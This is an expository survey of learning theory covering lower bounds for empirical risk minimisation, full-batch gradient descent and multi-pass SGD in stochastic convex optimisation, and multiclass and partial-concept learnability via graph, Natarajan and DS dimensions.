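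The average noise may well reveal which positions are in the sample. But two samples that differ in one example have almost the same average noise, while their codewords differ in a constant fraction of places. A maximum of many linear functions can turn this small difference in noise into the large difference between codewords, which a linear term cannot do.

### The message part and the code part

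Burla and Livni first explain the idea in dimension 6n², where the calculations are shorter. There are k = 2n² positions, so the n sampled positions are all different with probability at least 3/4, and we assume that they are. We split the parameters into w = (u, v), where the message part u has k coordinates and the code part v has 2k. Let r_S be the vector with a 1 in each sampled position and 0 elsewhere. The loss is

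f(w, i) = h(v, i) − uᵢ + max{0, p(w)} + ‖u‖²/(2√n) + γ‖v‖²,

where γ is a small positive number and

p(w) = max_T ( ⟨r_T, u⟩/(2n) − γ⟨c_T, v⟩ ).

The maximum is over all sets T of n positions. Every term is convex, and dividing the loss by 4 makes it 1-Lipschitz for n ≥ 2. The flat part of h has height (1 − ρ/2)/2, half that in Feldman's version, so that the loss starts to rise before the halfway point to a codeword. As before, ρ is a positive constant that depends on the code.

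The second term makes u encode the sample. Averaged over S, it equals −⟨r_S, u⟩/n, so large values of u lower it only in the sampled positions.

The linking term p converts this record into a codeword. A maximum of linear functions has the slope of whichever function is largest. When u is proportional to r_S, the largest function is the one for T = S, whose slope in v is −γc_S. The empirical risk therefore falls as v moves from the origin towards c_S, the codeword that overfits this sample.

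### Solving for the minimiser

To find the minimiser, suppose that h is flat there on every sampled example, and that p is positive with its maximum at T = S. Setting the gradient of the empirical risk to zero gives one equation for each part:

−r_S/n + r_S/(2n) + u/√n = 0, so u = r_S/(2√n),

−γc_S + 2γv = 0, so v = c_S/2.

Both parts have length 1/2, so w has length about 0.71 and lies inside the ball.

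We still have to check the two assumptions. For a sampled position i, the codewords in h(v, i) all differ from c_S, so their inner products with v are below (1 − ρ/2)/2, and h is indeed flat. As for p, the message term ⟨r_T, u⟩/(2n) equals 1/(4√n) when T = S. Any other set shares at most n − 1 positions with S, so its message term is smaller by at least 1/(4n^(3/2)). The code terms can change this comparison by at most γ. The maximum is therefore at T = S as long as

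γ < 1/(4n^(3/2)).

The empirical risk is strongly convex, so this point is its only minimiser.

A new example's position is outside the sample with probability 1 − 1/(2n). When it is, the message of c_S has +1 at that position, so h(v, i) is 1/2 instead of (1 − ρ/2)/2. This alone adds almost ρ/4 to the population risk, and the other terms add a little more. The excess risk therefore stays above a positive constant however large n is.

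With n = 100, the problem has 20,000 positions and 60,000 parameters. The message part of the minimiser is 0.05 in each of the 100 sampled positions and 0 in the others, and γ must be below 0.00025.

### How much ERM gains by overfitting

Suppose we keep the same u but set v to 0. Then p rises by γ/2 and the penalty on v falls by γ/4, so the empirical risk rises by γ/4, which is less than 1/(16n^(3/2)). This second candidate generalises well, with an excess risk of about 3/(8√n). For n = 100 and γ = 0.0002, its empirical risk is 0.00005 above the minimum.

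The margin γ cannot be much larger in this construction, because one example has little effect on p. The vector u has length at most 1 and has to record n positions, so each entry can only be of order 1/√n. Each position has weight of order 1/n in p. Changing one example therefore changes the message term by order n^(−3/2), and γ has to be smaller than that, or p might select the codeword of a different sample.

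A penalty on the length of w overcomes such a weak pull. With n = 100, γ = 0.0002 and a penalty of (λ/2)‖w‖² with λ = 0.2, the code part of the minimiser shrinks from length 0.5 to about 0.001. At that length the codeword loss is flat on every example, including new ones.

### Reducing the dimension to 6n

The full construction has only k = 2n positions, so some positions usually appear in the sample more than once. Burla and Livni replace −uᵢ with −⟨u, δᵢ⟩, where δᵢ is 1/n − 2 in position i and 1/n in all the others. These vectors average to zero over the distribution. Summed over the sample, they give

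r_S(j) = 1 − 2·(number of times position j appears).

This is 1 for an unseen position and −1, −3 or lower for a seen one, so the signs of r_S are the message of c_S. The maximum in the linking term is now over all sign vectors of length 2n.

The minimiser lies inside the ball if r_S is not too long. The squared length of r_S averages just under 4n, so by Markov's inequality it is at most 9n with probability above 1/2. The theorem's probability of 1/2 comes from this condition.

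For any λ up to 1/√n, the construction gives a λ-strongly convex, 7-Lipschitz loss whose exact minimiser has excess risk at least

min{ρ/(72λn^(3/2)), ρ/12}.

The result extends to approximate minimisers by the same inequality that showed how accurately we have to solve the regularised problem. By strong convexity, every ε-ERM is within √(2ε/λ) of the exact minimiser, so its population risk is lower by at most 7√(2ε/λ). When λ is of order n^(−3/2), the exact minimiser has constant excess risk, and so does every ε-ERM if ε is at most a small enough constant times n^(−3/2).

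The constants are small. With λ = 1/(6n^(3/2)) and the loss divided by 7 to make it 1-Lipschitz, the guaranteed excess risk of the exact minimiser is ρ/84, or about 0.0012 for ρ = 0.1. The 1/√n guarantee for SGD is below this only when n exceeds about 700,000, which means more than four million parameters. With a million examples, setting the code part to 0 gives a candidate that generalises, and its empirical risk is only about 10^(−12) above the minimum. This difference is detectable in 16-digit arithmetic, but not in the lower precision common in machine learning. The theorem establishes how the margin scales with n, but a practitioner minimising this loss would probably stop before reaching the bad region.

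At a fixed accuracy, even the best-case ERM therefore needs a sample size proportional to d. Burla and Livni state the theorem only for constant excess risk, but a small change extends it to smaller ε. We make most examples blank, with loss 0 for every candidate. Blank examples don't move the minimiser, but they scale down its excess risk. If a fraction of order ε of the examples are non-blank, ERM needs order d/ε examples to collect enough non-blank ones. The number of non-blank examples varies between samples, but this affects only the constants. Every learner also needs order 1/ε² examples, so the best-case ERM needs as many as the worst-case ERM, up to logarithmic factors.

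### Strongly convex losses

Burla and Livni's construction also limits how much one can improve the stability bound of order 1/(λn) for ERM on λ-strongly convex losses. For every λ between n^(−3/2) and n^(−1/2), they give a λ-strongly convex, 1-Lipschitz problem in dimension 6n on which ERM has excess risk of order at least 1/(λn^(3/2)) with probability at least 1/2. The same holds for every ε-ERM with ε of order 1/(λn³). The lower and upper bounds differ by a factor of √n.

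The new lower bound shows that ERM is worse than other learners only when λ is below about 1/n. For any λ up to order 1/√n, the one-dimensional coin problem with a little curvature added already forces an excess risk of order 1/√n on every learner. Burla and Livni's own example is λ = n^(−1.01), where their bound is n^(−0.49), just above n^(−0.5). For n = 10,000 and without constants, the bounds on excess risk are:

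| λ | Lower bound for every learner | New lower bound for ERM | Upper bound for ERM |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.0001 | 0.01 |
| 0.001 | 0.01 | 0.001 | 0.1 |
| 0.0001 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 1 |
| 0.00001 | 0.01 | 0.1 | 1 |
| 0.000001 | 0.01 | 1 | 1 |

The upper bound is capped at 1 because the excess risk of a 1-Lipschitz loss on the unit ball is at most of order 1. ERM is optimal at λ = 0.01 and fails completely at λ = 0.000001, but the true rate between these values is unknown.

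### Near-minimisers and smooth losses

A second gap concerns how close to the minimum a learner must be before it has to fail. Regularised ERM is an ε-ERM with ε of order n^(−1/2), so at that tolerance some ε-ERM succeeds on every problem. The theorem shows that every ε-ERM can fail when ε is of order n^(−3/2). Burla and Livni leave open the range in between, which for n = 10,000 runs from 0.000001 to 0.01, ignoring constants.

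The open range of ε is narrower if failure means a constant excess risk. Regularised ERM with λ = 40/n is an ε-ERM with ε = 20/n, and its expected excess risk is at most λ/2 + 2/(λn) = 20/n + 0.05. With 10,000 examples, it gives a point within 0.002 of the empirical minimum whose expected excess risk is at most 0.052 on every problem. So for ε well above 1/n, the ε-ERMs cannot all fail by a constant, although they might all miss the optimal rate of 1/√n. Whether they can all fail by a constant remains open only for ε between n^(−3/2) and about 1/n.

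The construction also doesn't cover smooth losses. Feldman's smooth version doesn't settle the question, because the origin still succeeds there. The linking term needs kinks so that its slope can switch from one codeword to another when a single example changes. Smoothing them would blend the slopes of neighbouring pieces, which might leave the minimiser between several codewords, where the codeword loss is flat. In their ICML 2026 slides, Burla and Livni still listed both the smooth case and the gap for strongly convex losses as open.

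## Full-batch gradient descent on convex problems

The constructions so far show that bad minimisers exist, but not that a common algorithm finds them. Gradient descent stays at the origin on Feldman's losses, and a learner that stops early enough may avoid the bad region on Burla and Livni's problem.

Full-batch gradient descent (GD) is the most direct way to reduce the empirical risk. It works like one-pass SGD, except that each step uses the average of the subgradients of all n sample losses instead of a subgradient for one fresh example. After T steps with step size η, it outputs the average w̄ of its iterates.

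The regret bound for SGD did not need the examples to be random, so we can apply it to GD with F_S as the loss at every step:

F_S(w̄) − min F_S ≤ 1/(2ηT) + η/2.

With the usual choice of T = n steps and step size η = 1/√n, GD comes within 1/√n of the minimum empirical risk. Regularised ERM comes equally close and learns every convex problem with Lipschitz losses, but GD with these settings fails to learn some of them.

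### How two runs drift apart

Bassily, Feldman and colleagues (2020), in *Stability of Stochastic Gradient Descent on Nonsmooth Convex Losses*, gave the first guarantee for GD on such problems that does not depend on the dimension. They run GD on two samples that differ in one example and bound the distance δ_t between the two runs. At any given point, the two average gradients differ by at most 2/n. At two different points, the subgradients g and g′ of the same convex function satisfy ⟨g − g′, w − w′⟩ ≥ 0, which limits how fast the runs can separate. Together these facts give

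δ_{t+1}² ≤ δ_t² + 4η² + (4η/n)·δ_t,

and after T steps the distance is at most 2η√T + 4ηT/n.

The first term comes from kinks in the loss. Take the loss |w| in one dimension, and suppose that one run is just to the right of 0 and the other just to the left. The first steps to about −η and the second to about η, so two runs that almost coincided are now about 2η apart. This can happen at every step, but in the worst case each new separation is at right angles to the earlier ones, so the total distance is of order η√T instead of ηT.

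If the losses are smooth, a small enough gradient step never moves two points further apart. Hardt, Recht and Singer used this in *Train faster, generalize better* (2015) to prove a stability bound of only 2ηT/n for SGD on smooth convex losses, and the same argument covers GD. The usual settings then give an expected excess risk of at most 3/√n, as long as the gradient changes no more than 2√n times as fast as w.

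For general losses, adding the optimisation error to the stability bound gives

E F(w̄) − F(w⋆) ≤ 1/(2ηT) + η/2 + 2η√T + 4ηT/n.

At T = n and η = 1/√n, the third term alone is 2, the largest possible excess risk. But smaller steps and longer training make the bound useful. With T = n² and η of order n^(−3/2), every term is at most of order 1/√n, the best possible rate. For η = 1/(4n^(3/2)), the bound is about 3.5/√n, so 1,225 examples are enough for an expected excess risk of 0.1. GD then takes 1.5 million steps and computes about 1.8 billion gradients of individual losses. One-pass SGD needs 100 examples and 100 gradients for the same guarantee.

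This bound cannot give the best rate with fewer steps. ηT must be at least of order √n to keep the optimisation error small enough, and η√T must be at most of order 1/√n to limit the effect of the kinks. Dividing the first condition by the second shows that √T must be at least of order n. Bassily and colleagues extend the argument to step sizes that vary during training.

### Steering GD to a bad point

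Bassily and colleagues also proved that GD can be as unstable as their bound allows. In their example, all the points GD might reach are equally good, so its instability does not show that it overfits. One-pass SGD is also unstable on this example, yet it learns every convex problem.

*SGD Generalizes Better Than GD (And Regularization Doesn't Help)* combines this instability with the problem of unseen coordinates. A simplified version of its loss is

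Σ_k α_k w_k² + γ⟨v, w⟩ + max{0, max_k w_k},

where α is the usual list of random switches and γ is tiny. The vector v depends on the example: its k-th entry is −1 if switch k is off and n if it is on. Averaged over the sample, this entry is negative only if switch k was off in all n examples. The first step of GD therefore makes the unseen coordinates slightly positive and all others slightly negative.

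From then on, the last term is active. Its subgradient is e_k for one of the positive coordinates, so each step lowers one unseen coordinate to about −η. The first term would push a seen coordinate back towards 0, but no example in the sample penalises an unseen one. After T steps, w has moved by η along about T unseen coordinates, so its population risk is about η²T/2. The full construction essentially replaces the sum of squares with its square root, which raises the risk to order η√T, a constant when η = 1/√T.

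The problem needs at least T unseen coordinates, so its dimension d must be exponential in n. It therefore shows only that GD's sample size must grow logarithmically with d. *The Dimension Strikes Back with Gradients* (Schliserman, Sherman and Koren, 2024) raised this lower bound to order √d.

In *The Sample Complexity of Gradient Descent in Stochastic Convex Optimization* (2024), Livni used Feldman's codewords to close the remaining gap. The codewords now have entries 0 and 1, up to scaling, and the loss has a second term, max{0, max_i(−w_i)}. If no coordinate of w is negative, −e_i is a subgradient of this term for every coordinate i that is still 0. The next step can therefore raise any one of these coordinates to the step size η.

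Suppose first that we could see the whole sample when choosing the subgradients. We would pick a codeword missing from the sample and raise the GD iterate's coordinates one at a time where that codeword is non-zero, until the iterate is a multiple of the codeword. Throughout, the iterate's inner products with all other codewords stay below the threshold at which the codeword loss starts to rise, so that loss is flat on every sampled example. The loss is higher on a fresh example that includes the missing codeword.

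But the subgradient of one loss can depend only on its own example and the current point. Livni therefore adds a coordinate that stores the sample. Each possible example has its own number, and a tiny extra term in the loss makes the first step move this coordinate in proportion to the average of the numbers in the sample. If no two samples have the same average, the current point identifies the sample, and the subgradient can depend on the whole sample.

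GD's failure does not depend on a bad choice of subgradients. Livni shows this by replacing the loss with one that is differentiable at every point GD can visit and has the same gradients there. This is possible because there are finitely many samples, and so finitely many such points.

The result is that for T up to order n^(3/2) and η = 1/√T, GD can have excess risk of order

d/n + 1/√n

with probability at least 1/2. When T is at least n, the upper bound for near-minimisers matches this up to a logarithm, so GD with the usual settings has no better guarantee than the worst-case ERM. The theorem concerns only how the risk scales, since the excess risk it guarantees is never more than about 0.000007 for a 4-Lipschitz loss.

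### Other full-batch methods

A different step size helps, but Schliserman and colleagues point out that even with the best step size for T steps, GD's worst-case excess risk in high dimension is of order T^(−1/4) when T is at most n². Ignoring constants, this is 0.1 for T = n = 10,000, compared with 0.01 for one-pass SGD.

*Never Go Full Batch (in Stochastic Convex Optimization)* (Amir, Carmon and colleagues, 2021) extends the limit to every method that accesses the sample only through the value and gradient of its empirical risk. Such a method needs order 1/ε⁴ steps, or else a sample that grows with the dimension. To match SGD's rate, it must take order n² steps and compute order n³ individual gradients, while SGD computes n. The limit still holds if the method uses momentum, adaptive step sizes, second derivatives or added noise that is independent of the data. The noise in SGD's steps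 is different because it comes from individual examples, which a full-batch method never accesses separately. The proof uses a dimension d exponential in n, so for methods other than plain GD it establishes only a logarithmic dependence on d.

Regularisation does not reduce the number of steps either. With λ of order ε, an approximate solver must bring the penalised risk within order ε³ of its minimum to guarantee success. GD with suitably decreasing steps comes within order 1/(λT) after T steps, so it again takes order 1/ε⁴ steps. The lower bound of Amir and colleagues shows that no full-batch solver can avoid this in general.

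### A second pass of SGD

In practice, SGD usually passes over the data several times, but its guarantee can fail after the second pass. Vansover-Hager and colleagues worked out how this failure depends on the step size and the number of passes.

For every n of at least 24, they construct a problem in about 512n dimensions with 4-Lipschitz losses. After K ≥ 2 passes, or T = nK steps, the excess risk is of order

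η√T + 1/(ηT)

with probability at least 1/2, up to a maximum that does not depend on n. The result holds for K up to n² and for any order of the examples within each pass. At η = 1/√n, which is optimal for one pass, the first term is already √2 after two.

The construction uses Livni's idea of storing the sample in the current point. During the first pass, SGD stays at the origin except in the coordinate that stores the examples. By the end of the pass, this coordinate identifies the whole sample, so the subgradients of the second pass can lead SGD towards a codeword that appears in none of the examples. This could not happen during the first pass, because each fresh example has probability 1/2 of including any codeword chosen before it is drawn.

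Drawing examples at random with replacement only delays the problem. By the coupon-collector argument, SGD has probably drawn every example in the sample after order n log n steps, and the same lower bound then applies.

The upper bound has the same form as for GD, with terms of order η√T, 1/(ηT) and ηT/n, and it matches the lower bound for up to n passes. In high dimension, the best step size for two passes therefore gives a worst-case excess risk of order n^(−1/4), much worse than the 1/√n after one pass. Getting back to 1/√n takes about n passes with η of order n^(−3/2).

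These rates are weak evidence against making several passes in practice. For 34 or more passes, where the main proof gives an explicit constant, the excess risk it guarantees is at most about 0.00004. The losses in the proof also have kinks. For smooth losses, the bound by Hardt and colleagues limits the expected gap between population and empirical risk to 2K/√n after K passes' worth of random draws, which is 0.04 for two passes over 10,000 examples. Vansover-Hager and colleagues leave open how quickly the overfitting develops within the second pass, and whether a second pass can do similar harm in linear prediction, where uniform convergence holds.

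### Training for too long

The ηT/n term in the stability bound grows as training continues, even if the steps are so small that η√T is negligible. Until 2026, the best evidence that GD overfits in this way came from a 2021 construction that required ηT to be exponential in n.

Burla and Livni reduced this to order n^(3/2). With ηT of that order and small enough steps, GD comes so close to the minimum that their theorem on near-minimisers applies. For shorter training they analyse GD's path directly. They prove that whenever ηT exceeds √n, some problem in dimension 6n gives GD an excess risk of order

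√(ηT/n^(3/2)),

up to a constant maximum, with probability at least 1/2.

As in the ERM construction, a linking term pulls the code part of w towards the overfitting codeword with strength γ. After T steps the code part has length about γηT, so a stronger pull would make GD overfit more. But the linking term selects the right codeword only if the code part contributes less to it than changing one example does. The code part's contribution is of order γ²ηT, and the effect of changing one example is of order n^(−3/2). The largest γ allowed therefore gives the code part a length of about √(ηT/n^(3/2)).

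The upper and lower bounds agree at ηT = √n but differ for larger ηT. At ηT = n = 10,000, ignoring constants, the lower bound is 0.1 and the upper bound is 1. The bounds therefore leave open whether GD trained for this long learns at a slower rate that does not depend on the dimension or fails completely. Earlier work had already found excess risk of order ηT/n in one dimension for GD that is not restricted to the unit ball. Burla and Livni argue that this example reflects losses that grow without limit as w moves away from the origin, not a weakness of GD.

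The following table compares three ways of running GD on 10,000 examples when d is a large multiple of n, again without constants:

| Step size η | Steps T | Gap to the empirical minimum | Worst-case excess risk |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| n^(−1/2) = 10^(−2) | n = 10⁴ | 0.01 | constant |
| n^(−3/2) = 10^(−6) | n² = 10⁸ | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| n^(−5/2) = 10^(−10) | n⁴ = 10¹⁶ | 0.000001 | constant |

All three settings use the same sample and kind of gradient. The first fits the sample no more closely than the second, but fails because its large steps make it unstable at kinks. In the third, η√T is as small as in the second, but GD brings the empirical risk so close to its minimum that it overfits. GD needs order 1/ε² examples in any dimension with the second setting, but can need a number proportional to d with the other two.

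## Classification with many labels

ERM can do much worse than other learners in classification too, not only on the convex problems discussed so far. This can happen because there are many labels or because some classifiers are undefined at some objects. ERM is close to the best learner only in binary classification with classifiers that are defined everywhere.

### Two ERM rules for one class

Daniely and colleagues compare two ERM rules on the same class. The domain has N points, and the labels are its subsets plus one default label. For each subset A, the class contains a classifier h_A that gives the label A to every point in A and the default label to every other point. One of these classifiers generates the labels, without errors.

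If any label in the sample is not the default, it identifies the target, because only h_A outputs the label A. Every ERM rule then returns the target. ERM rules can differ only when every label in the sample is the default. In that case, h_A fits the sample for every set A that contains no sampled point.

The first rule then returns the classifier for the empty set, which outputs the default label everywhere. This classifier is wrong only on the target's set, so the rule fails only if that set has probability above ε and the sample misses it. As with the cautious ERM in the coupon-collector example, ln(1/δ)/ε examples are therefore enough for any N. For ε = 0.01 and δ = 0.05, this is 300 examples.

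The second rule returns h_A for the set A of all points that are not in the sample. This classifier also fits the sample, but if the target is the default classifier, it is wrong at every unseen point. With a million equally likely points and 1,000 examples, its error is at least 99.9%, while the first rule makes no errors.

To see how the second rule depends on ε, suppose one point has probability 1 − 2ε and the others share the remaining 2ε equally. The error stays above ε until the sample contains half of the rare points, which takes about 0.35·N/ε examples, or about 35,000 for 1,000 rare points and ε = 0.01. Daniely and colleagues also consider an infinite domain, with finite sets and their complements as labels. The first rule still needs only 300 examples there, but the second fails at every sample size because the distribution can be spread over as many points as we like.

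Uniform convergence fails too, since the second rule's output has empirical risk 0 and population risk close to 1. In binary classification, this kind of failure would mean that every learner is slow. For any subset of the points, the class contains a classifier that is right on that subset and wrong on the rest. With two labels, a wrong classifier must give the other label, so the class would shatter the points and the learner would have to guess the labels it hadn't seen. Here each classifier has its own label for the points it gets wrong. If that classifier were the target, one example with that label would identify it, so a learner that has seen only default labels can safely predict the default.

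### How much the worst ERM can lose

The graph dimension of a class, d_G, is the largest number of points on which its classifiers can be wrong in every pattern. That is the size of the largest set of points that has a reference labelling such that, for every subset, some classifier in the class agrees with the reference on the subset and disagrees with it at all the other points. In the example, d_G is N. With two labels, d_G equals the VC dimension.

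The graph dimension d_G determines how many samples the worst-case ERM needs in the error-free case. Daniely and colleagues prove a lower bound of order (d_G + log(1/δ))/ε and an upper bound of order (d_G log(1/ε) + log(1/δ))/ε. The upper bound follows from applying the binary theorem after replacing each classifier h with a binary classifier on pairs (x, y), which outputs 1 if h(x) = y and 0 otherwise. The VC dimension of this new class is d_G.

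A lower bound on the number of examples any learner needs uses a different quantity, the Natarajan dimension. This is the largest number of points for which we can choose two labels at each point so that the class produces every combination of them. In the example it is 1. With k labels, the graph dimension is at most 4.67·log₂ k times the Natarajan dimension, so the worst-case ERM needs at most order log(k)·log(1/ε) times as many examples as the best learner. The example has about 2^N labels, so log₂ k is about N, but in an ordinary problem with 1,000 labels it is only about 10.

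*Optimal Learners for Multiclass Problems* (Daniely and Shalev-Shwartz, 2014) shows that the gap also appears in linear classifiers, which score each label by an inner product with a parameter vector w and output the label with the highest score. With p parameters, a suitable learner needs order (p·log(1/ε) + log(1/δ))/ε examples for any number of labels k, while some ERMs on some of these classes need order p·log(k)/ε. Daniely and Shalev-Shwartz prove this by fitting the whole example above into a linear class with three parameters. ERM is clearly at a disadvantage only when log k is much larger than log(1/ε), which again requires a very large number of labels.

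### When every proper learner fails

In the example, choosing the right ERM solves the problem. Daniely and colleagues generalised this solution to any ERM that outputs only labels that appear in the sample. The error of such a rule is at most of order (d_Nat·log(n) + log(1/δ))/n, where d_Nat is the Natarajan dimension. This bound does not depend on the number of labels. Daniely and colleagues also conjectured that every class has a good ERM.

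Daniely and Shalev-Shwartz refuted the conjecture by keeping only the classifiers h_A for which A contains exactly half of the N points, which removes the default classifier from the class. Suppose that points are drawn uniformly from outside the target's set A, so that every label is the default. A proper learner has to output h_B for some set B of N/2 points, and is wrong on every point of B that lies outside A. To do well, it has to work out which half of the domain never occurs.

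With N = 1,000 and 100 examples, the sample contains about 91 different points. If the learner chooses B at random among the unseen points, its error is about 45%. An improper learner can output the default label everywhere and make no errors.

In general, every proper learner needs order (N + log(1/δ))/ε examples on this class, while the improper learner needs ln(1/δ)/ε. Daniely and Shalev-Shwartz then combine the classes for all even N into one class with infinitely many labels. This class is learnable, but no proper learner can learn it, so every ERM fails however large the sample is. In binary classification, where removing the empty classifier had a similar effect, requiring the learner to be proper increases the number of examples needed by at most a factor of order log(1/ε).

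Every ERM also fails on Burla and Livni's convex problem, but regularised ERM and one-pass SGD succeed there, and both are proper learners. The class of half-sized sets contains a good classifier, but a proper learner cannot find it unless its sample covers much of the domain.

### The DS dimension

A learnable class can have infinite graph dimension, so the graph dimension does not determine which classes are learnable. In 2014, Daniely and Shalev-Shwartz proposed another generalisation of the VC dimension, now called the Daniely–Shalev-Shwartz (DS) dimension. A class DS-shatters a set of points if the labellings it produces on them include a finite, non-empty collection in which, for every labelling and every point, another labelling differs from the first at that point and nowhere else. The DS dimension, d_DS, is the size of the largest set that the class DS-shatters.

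With two labels, the collection has to contain all possible labellings, so d_DS equals d_VC. With more labels, it can be much sparser. Suppose the first of two points can have label a, b or c and the second can have label 1, 2 or 3. The six labellings

a1, b1, b2, c2, c3, a3

have the required property. From b2, for example, we can change the first label to get c2 or the second to get b1. But no two labels at the first point appear in all four combinations with two labels at the second, so the Natarajan dimension is only 1.

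Such a collection makes learning hard for the same reason as a shattered set in binary classification. If we draw the target at random from the collection and hide its label at one point, at least two labellings fit all the other labels, and they are equally likely, so any guess is wrong at least half the time. In the example with subsets as labels, such a collection exists on one point but not on two, because a label other than the default determines the label of every other point. The class therefore has DS dimension 1, even though its graph dimension is N.

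Daniely and Shalev-Shwartz proved that a learnable class must have finite DS dimension. The converse remained open until Brukhim, Carmon and colleagues (2022) proved, in *A Characterization of Multiclass Learnability*, that every class of finite DS dimension is learnable. Their learner first narrows each object's possible labels to a short list and then chooses from it. It needs on the order of (d_DS^(3/2) + log(1/δ))/ε examples, up to logarithmic factors.

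*A Characterization of Multiclass Learnability* (Brukhim et al., 2022) settled an older question by showing that a finite Natarajan dimension is not always enough for learning when there are infinitely many labels. It constructs a class with Natarajan dimension 1 and infinite DS dimension. No learner can learn this class, although no two points can each take either of two labels independently. With finitely many labels, a finite Natarajan dimension is enough.

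Voting over ERMs gave an optimal learner for every binary class, but it does not for every class with many labels. *Is Efficient PAC Learning Possible with an Oracle* (2024) shows that some classes of DS dimension 1 cannot be learned with any finite number of calls to an ERM, however the learner combines the results.

### The optimal sample size

The power 3/2 in the bound by Brukhim and colleagues was unnecessary. Pabbaraju (2026), in *The Optimal Sample Complexity of Multiclass and List Learning*, proves that for every class of DS dimension d_DS, some learner has error at most ε with probability 1 − δ on error-free data as soon as

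n ≥ 9.64·(d_DS + log(2/δ))/ε.

This matches a known lower bound up to a constant, even with infinitely many labels.

The learner is a majority vote over one-inclusion graph predictors, each trained on a longer initial part of the sample than the last. With more than two labels, each edge of the graph is a group of two or more labellings that differ only at one point. When that point's label is hidden, the predictor chooses one labelling from the group and is wrong if any of the others is the true one. A group of g labellings therefore contributes g − 1 mistakes. If the average number of mistakes per labelling is at most d_DS for every finite set of labellings, the choices can be made so that no labelling has more than d_DS mistakes.

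Daniely and Shalev-Shwartz had conjectured such a bound on the average, up to a constant factor. In the proof, Pabbaraju takes a finite set W of labellings, writes the labels as numbers and considers all real-valued functions on W. Hanneke and co-authors had proved earlier in 2026 that every such function is a linear combination of products of powers of the labels, where each product uses the labels of at most d_DS points. We can therefore choose |W| of these products as a basis.

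Fix a point i, and suppose the labellings form G groups at that point. A product that does not involve point i has the same value throughout each group. The functions with this property form a space of dimension G, so at most G of the products leave out point i, and at least |W| − G involve it. The number of mistakes at point i is |W| − G, so it is at most the number of products that involve i. Summed over all points, the number of mistakes is at most the number of times a product involves a point, which is at most d_DS·|W|. The average per labelling is therefore at most d_DS.

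The small constant also makes the bound interesting for binary classification, where d_DS = d_VC. For d_VC = 10, ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.05, the bound is about 1,320 examples, compared with 2,150 for the classical ERM bound and 286,000 for Hanneke's voting learner. The drawback is again the computation that the one-inclusion graph requires.

With noisy labels, the best learner needs order

d_DS/ε + (d_Nat + log(1/δ))/ε²

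examples, up to logarithmic factors. Pabbaraju obtains this by combining the error-free result with the analysis in *Sample Complexity of Agnostic Multiclass Classification* (2025). The DS dimension determines the cost of finding a short list of plausible labels, and the usually smaller Natarajan dimension determines the cost of choosing among them despite the noise.

The number of labels is enormous when each label is a whole text. In *The Optimal Sample Complexity of Learning Autoregressive Chain-of-Thought*, Li (2026) studies programs that write a text one token at a time, where a single wrong token makes the whole output wrong. On the order of (d_DS + log(1/δ))/ε error-free examples are enough, where d_DS is the DS dimension of the class of rules for choosing the next token. This bound does not depend on the length of the text, whereas an earlier bound, for a learner that outputs any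 rule consistent with the sample texts, grows with the logarithm of the length.

### Classifiers that are undefined at some objects

ERM can fail with only two labels if classifiers may be undefined at some objects. Alon, Hanneke, Holzman and Moran introduced classes of such classifiers, called partial concept classes, in 2021. An undefined value counts as a mistake whatever the true label is. The VC dimension is defined as before, so undefined values do not count towards shattering.

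Partial classes can express assumptions about the data. Suppose that all objects are vectors of length at most 1, and that a linear classifier is undefined at every point within distance γ of its boundary. Without this gap, linear classifiers through the origin have a VC dimension equal to the number of coordinates, as *Borsuk-Ulam and Replicable Learning of Large-Margin Halfspaces* (2025) notes. With the gap, the VC dimension is at most 1/γ², regardless of the number of coordinates.

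To see this, suppose the class shatters m points x₁, …, x_m. For every choice of signs σ₁, …, σ_m, there is a unit vector w with σᵢ⟨w, xᵢ⟩ ≥ γ for all i. Adding these inequalities shows that σ₁x₁ + … + σ_m x_m has length at least γm. But for random signs, the average squared length of this sum is at most m. So γ²m² ≤ m, and m is at most 1/γ², which is 100 for γ = 0.1.

Finite VC dimension is still enough for learning. With error-free labels, the target is defined at every sampled object and at the new one. The one-inclusion graph algorithm can therefore ignore classifiers that are undefined at any of these n + 1 objects. On these objects, the remaining classifiers form an ordinary binary class of VC dimension at most d_VC, so the expected error is again at most d_VC/(n + 1).

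ERM has no such guarantee, as a small change to the class of half-sized sets shows. Let h_B now output 0 outside B and be undefined on B. No classifier outputs 1, so the VC dimension is 0, and a learner that always predicts 0 needs no data. But ERM still has to choose a set B, and with N = 1,000 and 100 examples its error can again be about 45%. Uniform convergence also fails. A VC dimension of 0 limits which labels the classifiers output, but not where they are undefined.

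In this example, we could fix ERM by replacing every undefined value with 0, but this does not work in general. Alon and co-authors found an easily learned partial class that no fully defined class of bounded VC dimension can represent, as *Multiclass Learnability Beyond the PAC Framework* (2022) recounts. Any way of filling in the undefined values makes the VC dimension infinite, so the usual guarantee for ERM no longer applies.

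For noisy labels, Zou proved in November 2026 that on the order of (d_VC + log(1/δ))/ε² examples are enough, the same order as for fully defined classes. The best earlier bound multiplied the d_VC term by log²(d_VC/ε), which is about 48 when d_VC = 10 and ε = 0.01.

Zou's proof bounds how well the classifiers in a class can match random labels, counting every undefined value as a mismatch. Such a bound implies uniform convergence for fully defined classifiers but not for partial ones. For example, the classifiers h_B match only half of the random labels on average, since they never output 1. But their mistakes can follow any pattern, because some h_B is undefined at exactly the sampled points where the pattern has a mistake. Zou therefore avoids ERM and uses the bound to construct a learner that predicts one hidden label from the others, then averages its predictions as Mathiasen and colleagues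 do.
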